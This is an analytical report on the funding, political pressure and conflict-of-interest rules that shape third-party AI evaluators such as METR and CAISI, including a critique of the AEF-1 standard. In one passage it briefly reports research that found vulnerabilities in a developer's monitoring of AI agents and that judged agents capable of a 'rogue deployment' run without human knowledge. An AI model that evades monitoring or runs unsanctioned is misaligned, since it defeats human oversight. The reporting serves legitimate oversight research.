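A grantmaker can also decide which evaluators exist. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, quotes a Coefficient Giving job advertisement about "strategy-driven creation of new grantees", which meant finding gaps in the field, recruiting founders and starting projects to fill them. It also quotes the founder of a small AI safety platform, who described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He is not a neutral source, because Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, but the advertisement suggests he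 was right about how much the funder's view of the field matters.

Grants also affect hiring, and this effect can outlast the grant. An organisation with money to study loss of control over AI will hire people who think it is important, and those people then help choose the next recruits and projects. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limits her recruiting to some degree, especially because AI companies pay so much. But in 2026 she said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

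Finally, evaluators need donors to renew their grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites tax filings in which Redwood Research, METR's partner in the Hugging Face investigation, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept working by drawing on its reserves. The fall may be less severe than it looks, because American charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. Still, an organisation with such uneven reported revenue has good reason to consider what its next large donor would like to read.

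Having many donors helps only if they decide independently. A standard way to count independent donors is:

effective number of donors = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of each donor's share)

Suppose one donor supplies 40% of a budget and six others supply 10% each. The squares of these shares add up to 0.22, which gives about 4.5 effective donors. Now suppose four of the six smaller donors follow the large donor's recommendations. The evaluator still lists seven donors on its website, but it effectively has one that supplies 80% and two that supply 10% each, so the effective number falls to 1.5.

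### A map of the funding

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), a preliminary study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Developers had carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and in some cases a developer funds an organisation that helps evaluate its systems.

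The money for the outside evaluations came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. In a concentration test, the funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance. This is expected because some donors are far richer than others and some care far more about AI. The result shows that a few sources matter a great deal, but it can't show whether they changed any findings.

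Concentrated funding can mislead readers who count evaluators. If five organisations depend on the same donor, and that donor considers one kind of risk unimportant, perhaps none of them will look for it. When all five then find no problem with a model, readers could mistake their findings for five independent opinions.

The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It would overstate the concentration of funding if there are many small undisclosed donors, and understate it if a rich donor gives through several charities that appear as separate funders. Brundage and colleagues found that developers also leave some outside evaluators unnamed in their system cards, and nobody can trace the funding of an unnamed evaluator. A count of evaluations also gives a short test the same weight as a months-long investigation.

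### Donors with a stake in developers

Critics worry most about donors who would profit if a developer did well. According to the essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in May 2021 and also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR, which assesses Anthropic, lists that fund's recommendations among its sources of support. The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how large this support is.

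Critics of Coefficient Giving point to its co-founder Holden Karnofsky's personal ties to Anthropic. He joined the company's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had directly influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but objected that no mechanism exists to prevent this.

This matters less for METR than critics of the whole field sometimes imply, because METR's donor list does not name Coefficient Giving. But the list ends with "many others", and Open Philanthropy included METR's tasks among its examples of benchmarks in use. According to the essay, METR's predecessor received a grant of about $1.5 million in 2022, which is small compared with the $71 million METR has just raised.

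The case for donor influence at SaferAI, which rates developers on their safety practices, is much weaker. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as its main funder and says that SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first. The paper also says that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, but the scores it reports (2.2, then 1.9, then the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5) show only two reductions.

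The essay also has errors in its larger numbers. It gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. It describes a pledge by Anthropic's founders, worth up to $37.8 billion, as roughly seven times that sum, but $37.8 billion is more than a hundred times $336 million. Its claims about SaferAI, including the lowered ratings that would count in SaferAI's favour, need confirmation from SaferAI's own records before readers can rely on them much.

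Some donors have moved their shares in AI companies into charities, so they no longer profit personally. This removes the most obvious motive but leaves a weaker one, because the charity's grants still depend on the share price. If a charity holds $1 billion of a developer's shares and gives away 5% of its assets a year, a 10% fall in the share price eventually cuts its grants by $5 million a year. An evaluator that receives a tenth of those grants would lose $500,000 a year. Few evaluation reports would move a share price by 10%, so the evaluator probably has more reason to keep the donor's goodwill than to protect the share price.

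A pledge by Anthropic's co-founders could greatly increase donors' influence over evaluators. In January 2026, all seven promised to give away 80% of their wealth. They named no recipients, but some of the money could reach organisations that evaluate Anthropic, or grantmakers that fund those organisations.

Evaluators can also own shares themselves. According to *Support Us*, Epoch AI, the maker of FrontierMath, invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Because the portfolio is diversified, Epoch AI has little reason to favour one developer over another, but it does have a mild interest in the industry's success.

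### Bak-Coleman's criticism

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman makes the most careful argument against the evaluators in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, published on 28 November 2026. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He traced the members' staff and money and repeatedly found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

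One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight. Hedley's staff page says he advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose pooled funds also support METR. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was once a founding adviser to Transluce. The second tie makes the two evaluators less useful as checks on each other, though it gives neither a reason to favour a developer.

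Bak-Coleman then uses METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to criticize it. The policy asks staff to write down every potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, where a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" pays for the inspectors of BP and Shell. He expects some people to point to donors who gave away their shares and former employees who sold theirs, and answers that the structure of the arrangement matters more than anyone's intentions.

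The oil comparison is persuasive about how the funding looks, but it leaves out that many of these donors pay for evaluation because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. An equivalent oil investor would fear that oil would end civilisation and pay people to look for evidence of it, which would be an unusual form of capture. A donor with this fear about AI might push evaluators to be too alarmed about AI in general and too lenient toward the one developer that the donor considers responsible enough to invest in.

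Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to map the ties and asks readers to report mistakes. His conclusion does not depend on any single tie, because he argues that the public needs a reason to trust evaluators and that placing a charity between evaluators and the investors doesn't provide one. He is right that this is a problem even if every report is honest. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, adds that the Forum's own standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

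El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

### The case for the evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones, a stricter policy than its critics' diagrams suggest. The rule used to be looser. In her earlier post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She gave this and free access to models as examples of METR's conflicting incentives. METR still makes significant use of free tokens.

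The current rule would stop Anthropic's founders from donating directly to METR while they work at Anthropic. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a donation to a grantmaker whose staff then chose on their own to fund METR, because the founders would not have directed the money there.

METR has also published findings that an investor in Anthropic might not welcome. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without humans knowing.

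These reports make it hard to believe that donors have bought Anthropic general protection from criticism, but they are weaker evidence against a subtler preference for Anthropic over its rivals. A donor who fears AI would welcome an alarming report about four companies, and a finding that applies to all four does not hurt Anthropic's position against the others. The March report is better evidence because it concerns Anthropic alone. However, METR later found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring too, and nobody has shown whether it judged the two companies by the same standard.

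Evaluators' best defence for relying on donors may be that they have few better sources of money. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. But if developers pay, evaluators must worry about their next contract, and government money brings political interests. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that the field needs "a viable business model" and asked who was going to pay. Coefficient Giving has itself publicly appealed for more funders to enter the field. An evaluator that refused every donor with a stake in AI would struggle to find any, because ordinary stock-market funds now hold large amounts of AI shares.

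### Telling influence from a tie

A financial tie shows that a donor had an opportunity to influence an evaluator. To show that the donor used that opportunity, critics would need evidence that the evaluator's work would have been different without the money.

A donor's email asking for a softer conclusion would be strong, direct evidence of donor influence, and so would a draft that changed after a donor had read it. METR and Redwood gave similar evidence about developers when they admitted that concern for future access had affected how they wrote the Hugging Face report. Neither Bak-Coleman nor *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a similar admission about a donor.

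Scores could provide indirect evidence of donor influence. Suppose an evaluator whose donors own shares in developer A gives A 60 points and its rival B 50, while an evaluator without such donors gives them 55 and 52. The first evaluator puts A ahead by 10 points and the second by 3, and donor influence might explain the 7-point difference. Comparing the leads removes the effect of one evaluator scoring more harshly overall than the other. Both would still need to use the same criteria, because measuring different things could also change the lead. Even then, one pair of evaluators could differ by chance.

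Timing would also help distinguish a donor's influence from an evaluator's long-held opinions. If the evaluator scored a developer's systems more generously soon after the donor bought shares in the developer, and more harshly again after the donor's grant ended, the donor's influence would be the more likely explanation.

But a before-and-after comparison would miss what may be the most important way donors influence evaluators, which is by choosing whom to fund. A donor can fund only people who already share the donor's views, so the grants don't change anyone's mind. The pool of evaluators would then favor those views even though each member was sincere, and this would be capture under the definition used here. To detect it, researchers would have to compare evaluators that won grants with similar applicants that narrowly missed out, and check whether the two groups study different risks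 or judge the same developers differently. They would need the grantmaker's cooperation, because only the grantmaker knows which applicants narrowly missed out.

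## How political pressure reaches reviewers

Like a donor, a government can fund evaluators, but it can also appoint and dismiss reviewers, define what counts as a biased answer and refuse to buy systems that fail its tests. All of these powers have legitimate uses. Voters elect governments partly to set the priorities of public bodies, so a new direction after an election is not in itself capture. The danger is that officials will choose reviewers for the findings they expect them to reach, or that reviewers will learn which findings could get them dismissed.

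### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order limiting which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, federal agencies may buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

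The order justifies this with three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its images. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first example is a factual error that almost any reviewer would mark down. But the order's definition of DEI also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. A reviewer who reads that definition strictly could fail a model for accurately describing research on either concept.

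Changing a definition can change a score even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose reviewers check 200 answers and find 10 biased, so the model scores 95% for neutrality. If a new definition makes 20 more answers count as biased, the score falls to 85%, although the model and the reviewers are the same.

The White House budget director, Russell Vought, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), told agencies how to apply the order. His guidance of 11 December 2025 repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply at least four things:

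- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document such as a system card
- resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about training, content filters and changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and can request the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One method in the guidance is to give a model pairs of prompts on political topics and compare the answers. People of different parties may disagree about whether two answers are even-handed, so the result may depend on who grades them.

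The agency buying the model judges whether it complies. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The policy is milder than its title suggests, because Vought told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, and the order tells them to give vendors latitude in how they comply.

Lawfare, a legal affairs site, criticises the guidance as too weak, arguing that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get "a free pass". The complaint about existing contracts is slightly overstated, because Vought asked agencies to amend them where practicable, and in any case before extending them. The complaint about self-evaluation is stronger, because a vendor that chooses both the test and the graders has little reason to choose ones that would make its model look biased.

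Agencies have since started to put the policy into contracts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers to include the principles in every new order for a language model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft again called DEI a dogma and let the government test systems and suspend their use, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). It required contractors only to make commercial efforts to comply. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the June version would require them to ensure compliance. GSA took comments on that version until 3 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause,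 Seeks Feedback*.

The order binds agencies and vendors rather than reviewers, and the guidance exempts testing methods that agencies develop for general use. The order therefore influences reviewers indirectly. A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to build its bias tests around the government's definition and to hire graders who will apply it. There is no documented case of anyone changing an individual score because of the order.

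### The American testing centre

The US government's main AI testing unit is part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 Trump told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By November the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably for that reason. Staff can learn more about what their superiors want from the first renaming, because it removed the word "safety".

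In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him when it realised he had worked at Anthropic.

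Because of his old job, it would have been reasonable to worry about him overseeing tests of Anthropic's models. He could have withdrawn from those tests, though that would have been awkward for the head of a small centre with few major developers to test. But some officials thought he was removed because of the feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If they were right, the administration was punishing him for his link to an opponent, and the removal should not be understood as enforcement of a conflict-of-interest rule.

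Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. But Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that an official described the appointment as temporary from the start, so Fall's departure is weak evidence of pressure. Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director.

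The government intervened most clearly in what the centre published. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order, according to people cited second-hand by the Hindustan Times. The centre continued to test models internally.

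Officials had a serious argument for more control, because some new models could carry out cyberattacks and a public assessment might help an attacker. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were working together on the president's AI plans and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. But some officials thought Cairncross and his allies were using the halt to gain influence over testing. Both security and influence could have been motives. Security concerns would justify removing dangerous details more easily than withholding every assessment.

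The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre still wasn't publishing and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters hoped being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

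The record shows control over who led the centre and what the public could read. The article does not report an altered finding, and there is no documented case of an official telling one of the centre's reviewers to change a score. Outsiders would struggle to discover anything more, because they can't compare an unpublished assessment with the evidence behind it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework from the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit.

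Small budgets can also restrain reviewers. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts CAISI's funding at $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the previous two financial years. The first of those budgets was set under Biden, so the low figure isn't evidence that Trump punished the centre. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could use more money, partly because experts can earn far more in private companies. A bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year, though he thinks it will need closer to $100 million.

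### Britain's institute

In February 2025 Britain's government also renamed its testing body, the AI Safety Institute, the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Like a donor's priorities, this choice affects what gets studied, so the institute's reports will contain little about bias. Ministers may well have been right, though, to put a limited staff on the gravest dangers.

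The institute is also close to those in power. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. These ties give ministers and security officials easy ways to tell the institute what they want. They also seem to help the institute draw attention to its findings. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre.

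The British institute also has six to eight times the American centre's budget, depending on whether one uses Transformer's figures or the Associated Press's. Neither country has a documented case of political pressure on an individual score.

### When a conflict rule changes a panel

Two cases from outside AI show how officials can use a real concern about conflicts of interest to replace the people who advise them.

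On 9 June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should get which vaccines. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that persistent conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp. He cited a 2009 government inspector's report that found omissions on 97% of the disclosure forms of outside advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

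That report was real, but it covered forms from 2007, long before the 17 joined, and an omission on a form is not necessarily a hidden payment. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues later reported in JAMA that the share of the committee's members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Members who declared a conflict were already expected to abstain from the votes it affected. Some ties may go undeclared, but Kennedy did not publish a case against each member, which would have let outsiders check whether these 17 had any.

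His department also said that the Biden administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in 2024, so without dismissals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. That complaint is understandable from an elected government, but it would apply equally to a committee with no conflicts of interest. Kennedy named eight replacements two days after the dismissals. At least two had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, which is also a financial tie, though to the manufacturer's opponents. The dismissed members argued that the purge had stripped the vaccine programme of expertise.

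The second case began in October 2017, when Scott Pruitt, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, barred scientists from serving on the agency's advisory panels while they held its research grants. He said that members of three panels had received about $77 million in grants over three years, and that advisers should not depend financially on the agency they advise. This is a reasonable concern, similar to the one about evaluators who depend on fees from AI developers.

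The rule exempted state, local and tribal governments that received grants, and it did not bar scientists who worked for the companies the agency regulates. Critics said it would therefore remove academics and make room for industry scientists. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2019 that the share of academics on the agency's Science Advisory Board had fallen by 27 percentage points. The grant rule was probably one cause, but Pruitt also chose the replacements.

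Two federal trial courts dismissed challenges to the rule in 2019, but appeals courts revived both in 2020. In one case, the appeals court in Washington held that the agency had not properly explained why it was abandoning its earlier practice, and had not considered that the rule might exclude the best-qualified scientists. A federal judge in New York had reached a similar conclusion in a separate case and struck down the rule in April 2020. The agency did not appeal. Because these rulings concerned the agency's failure to justify the rule, they left open whether a better-explained ban would have been lawful. They came more than two years after the rule had begun to change the panels.

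In March 2021, Michael Regan, President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency, dismissed everyone on the agency's Science Advisory Board and its clean air committee, saying the panels needed a reset after political interference. The Trump administration dismissed the members of both panels again in January 2025. Once one party has dismissed a panel's members, the other can present its own dismissals as a way to repair the panel.

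The same thing could happen in AI evaluation. A government panel might have 20 candidates, ten of whom used to work for developers and tend to trust their safeguards. The other ten have lived on grants from donors who fear a catastrophe, and they tend to distrust those safeguards. Both kinds of funding create a real conflict of interest, but banning everyone who has received either would leave no candidates. An official who knew the candidates could get the preferred panel by banning only the kind of funding that the other group had received.

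### Protecting reviewers from dismissal

Fixed, staggered terms slow a takeover. If 12 reviewers serve six-year terms and two seats open each year, a new government will have filled only half the panel after three years. But the vaccine committee's members also had fixed terms, which did not stop Kennedy from dismissing them. Terms protect reviewers only if the government must also show cause, such as misconduct or a concealed conflict of interest, before it dismisses someone early. An independent hearing would make it harder to invent a cause.

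This protection can weaken democratic control. A government that fills most of the seats just before an election can bind its successor for years, which was part of Kennedy's complaint. If industry has already captured a panel, protected terms make the capture last longer. The US Supreme Court gave weight to a similar concern in 2020, when it ruled that Congress could not shield the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president, who answers to voters. But a reviewer who only reports scores has much less power than the bureau's head, who could make rules and punish companies, so voters have less need to control reviewers.

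If several bodies share the appointments, no single official can choose the whole panel. A legislature, a scientific academy and the government might each fill a third of the seats, whereas the European Commission alone selects the members of the EU's scientific panel on AI. But shared appointments take longer and make it less clear whom to blame for a bad panel. A body that dislikes the panel's work can also refuse to fill its share of the seats. If the academy draws its nominees from a narrow professional circle, voters have no direct way to change that.

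Neither measure protects a reviewer's budget. Obernolte's bill could make it harder to abolish the American centre, but a permanent centre can still lose its director or lack the money to test much.

Requiring ministers to publish their reasons is the safeguard that takes the least power away from elected officials. Ministers could still dismiss a reviewer or withhold a report, but they would have to say why, and courts and voters could judge the explanation. The environmental agency lost in court largely because its explanation was inadequate. For AI, a law could let ministers choose which risks the testers study but require the testers to publish each assessment by a set date or state why they are withholding it. Security agencies would object that even a stated reason can reveal a weakness, and they would be right about some findings on cyberattacks.

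## Disclosure rules and their gaps

When ministers must publish their reasons, outsiders can judge why a reviewer lost a job. Disclosure rules similarly require someone to reveal a reviewer's ties, so that others can decide how far to trust a score, or whether that reviewer should be scoring at all.

AI evaluation has few disclosure rules. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules and face potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, a voluntary document that evaluators wrote for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum.

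### What a disclosure rule has to settle

Whoever writes a disclosure rule has six things to decide:

- who must disclose, such as the reviewer, the reviewer's family or the whole evaluation organisation
- which ties count
- how far back to look
- how much money a tie must involve
- who receives the disclosure
- what follows from it, which may be publication, recusal (withdrawing from the judgement) or exclusion from the pool

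A weak choice on any one of these can let through ties that the rest of the rule would have caught. Suppose four members of an evaluation team used to work for the developer, and left six months, two years, three years and six years ago. None of them would have to disclose this under a rule that covers only present jobs. One would if the rule covered the past 12 months, and three would if it covered the past four years. Payment thresholds can leave similar gaps. If the threshold is $5,000, a reviewer who took two fees of $3,000 from one developer has to disclose them only if the rule adds fees together.

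A stricter disclosure rule is not always better. If 20 reviewers each list 15 ties, readers get 300 entries and may miss a pending job listed among conference dinners and ten-year-old lecture fees. Some good reviewers may also refuse to publish their spouse's investments. They might agree to tell a compliance officer in private, but then the public has to trust the officer.

Disclosure can also come too late. Many FrontierMath contributors received it only after they had done the work, so they couldn't use it to decide whether to take part.

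### AEF-1 and the open letter

Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and colleagues wrote AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The current text dates from 4 December 2025. Stosz chairs the Forum and heads governance at Transluce, and Foster works on policy at METR. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) confirms that its staff contributed to AEF-1. Dave and colleagues list Transluce, METR, RAND and SecureBio among the Forum's eight founding members.

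The evaluators therefore wrote the standard that readers are supposed to judge them by. They know the work best, but they also had a reason to avoid burdensome rules. The document now matters beyond the Forum because, according to Dave and colleagues, the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions.

Most of AEF-1 is about evaluators' working conditions. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, evaluators need at least the freedom to put any question to a model, and ideally a view of its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time for exploratory tests, and control over scope, methods and the presentation of results.

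Two conditions deal directly with conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist breaks this requirement into specific questions.

An evaluator that the developer controls fails section 2.2 whatever it reveals, but one with a conflict of interest can satisfy section 2.4 by disclosing it. The evaluation organisation completes the checklist on behalf of its staff. No outside body has to approve the answers, but readers can see them when the organisation publishes the checklist with its report.

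The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, goes further in some respects. It is addressed to the companies that choose evaluators, and it calls for conflicts to be mitigated as well as disclosed. It rules out any payment that depends on the findings, and any evaluation organisation that leading AI companies own or govern, or that does other significant business with them.

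The letter is vague as a disclosure rule, though, because it sets no period for past ties and does not define "significant". Its outright bans apply to organisations, so an individual reviewer's shares or job prospects fall only under the general duty to disclose and mitigate. The signatories included the heads of several organisations that could receive evaluation work, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The letter names AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms but says that "far more work will be necessary".

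### Past jobs and job offers

People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1. In his second post, on 3 December 2026, he argued that the standard is full of loopholes and gave a hypothetical example. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job.

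Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The general wording of section 2.4 surely would, because a job offer from the company under test is a potential conflict on any ordinary reading. But an evaluator who thought the offer unimportant, or wanted to hide it, could answer every question on the checklist truthfully without mentioning it. That leaves the decision to disclose with the person who has the conflict, which a checklist is meant to prevent.

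He also mocks AEF-1 for taking about 19 pages when the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about one. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of AEF-1 covers other subjects. His complaint about its sources is stronger. Nearly all of its 39 references are specific to AI, and he found no engagement with the long literature on conflicts of interest in medicine and elsewhere.

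That literature would have helped with the checklist question on employment, which covers only whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The question does not cover someone who resigned last month, finished a consulting contract last week or is waiting for an offer. By contrast, the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

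In one of Bak-Coleman's three real examples, METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was developing its systems, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own account of its process, so METR evidently disclosed them even though the question didn't require it. The example is therefore a stronger criticism of the checklist than of METR.

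Disclosing that a reviewer was job-hunting doesn't settle whether that person should have worked on the assessment. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, one of METR's two reports drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with Anthropic's employees. METR's staff had some disagreements about the findings. When a team is divided, one member's view can affect how strongly the conclusion is worded, and a reader who learns only that a member was job-hunting can't tell whether this happened.

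The second example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered OpenAI among other developers. The Forum's letter cites this report as an early use of AEF-1, but its checklist does not mention Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI. The third is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a report for Transluce that evaluated GPT-4o.

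Bak-Coleman found both men's ties on their own websites, so neither was hiding them, and he offers no evidence that the ties changed a finding. A former employee may even be harsher than a stranger. But someone who read only the checklist would have missed ties that most scientific journals would expect an author to declare.

The Forum could easily fix this by asking about the past four years and any current talks. Many evaluators would have to answer yes because they learned their trade at the developers. But a yes would only inform readers, not bar anyone from the work.

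### Competitors and relatives

Section 2.2 forbids a developer from controlling the evaluator that assesses it, but does not mention the developer's competitors. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each control an evaluator that assesses the other without breaching that section. Another part of section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but would not forbid the shareholding.

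He is right about the wording, and the gap matters because a competitor's influence can distort a ranking as much as the developer's own. In the earlier example of 20 reviewers, five reviewers with ties to the rival could have lowered developer A's average as much as A's own five raised it.

The September letter closes most of this gap, perhaps by accident. It excludes evaluators owned or governed by "frontier AI companies", and the plural covers competitors as well as the company under evaluation. The Forum could copy that wording into AEF-1.

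Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and if it still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a minority investor often has little. The letter's ban on ownership and control might not cover such a stake.

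The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a more useful rule for these cases. When they write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An AI panel could likewise let a reviewer who holds shares in a competitor explain how a safeguard works but not score it. The discussion could still sway the people who vote, but the panel would keep the reviewer's knowledge.

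Bak-Coleman also says that AEF-1 has "a soft spot for family, friends, and colleagues". In his invented case, the brother has given away his shares, but his sister would still profit from a good report. Section 2.4 would cover her shares if the evaluator considered them relevant, but again there is no specific question about them.

Stricter rules often have this gap too. The US regulation on conflicts of interest in federally funded health research covers the investments of a researcher's spouse and dependent children, but not those of a sister. US rules for financial auditors go further in one respect, barring a firm from auditing a company if a sibling of someone on the audit team has an accounting or financial oversight job there. No practical rule can cover every friend and former colleague, but asking reviewers about any close personal relationship with the developer's senior staff would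 catch the worst cases, if they answered honestly.

### Future access and donors' shares

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. He is right, but better drafting would not help much. Almost every evaluator of closed models has this hope, so disclosing it would not help readers distinguish between evaluators.

Adan and colleagues explain why a standard like AEF-1 doesn't handle the problem well. It assesses one evaluation at a time and assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be assessed. Adan and colleagues look instead at whether an evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results and keep working without permission from whoever supplies the models, computers or money.

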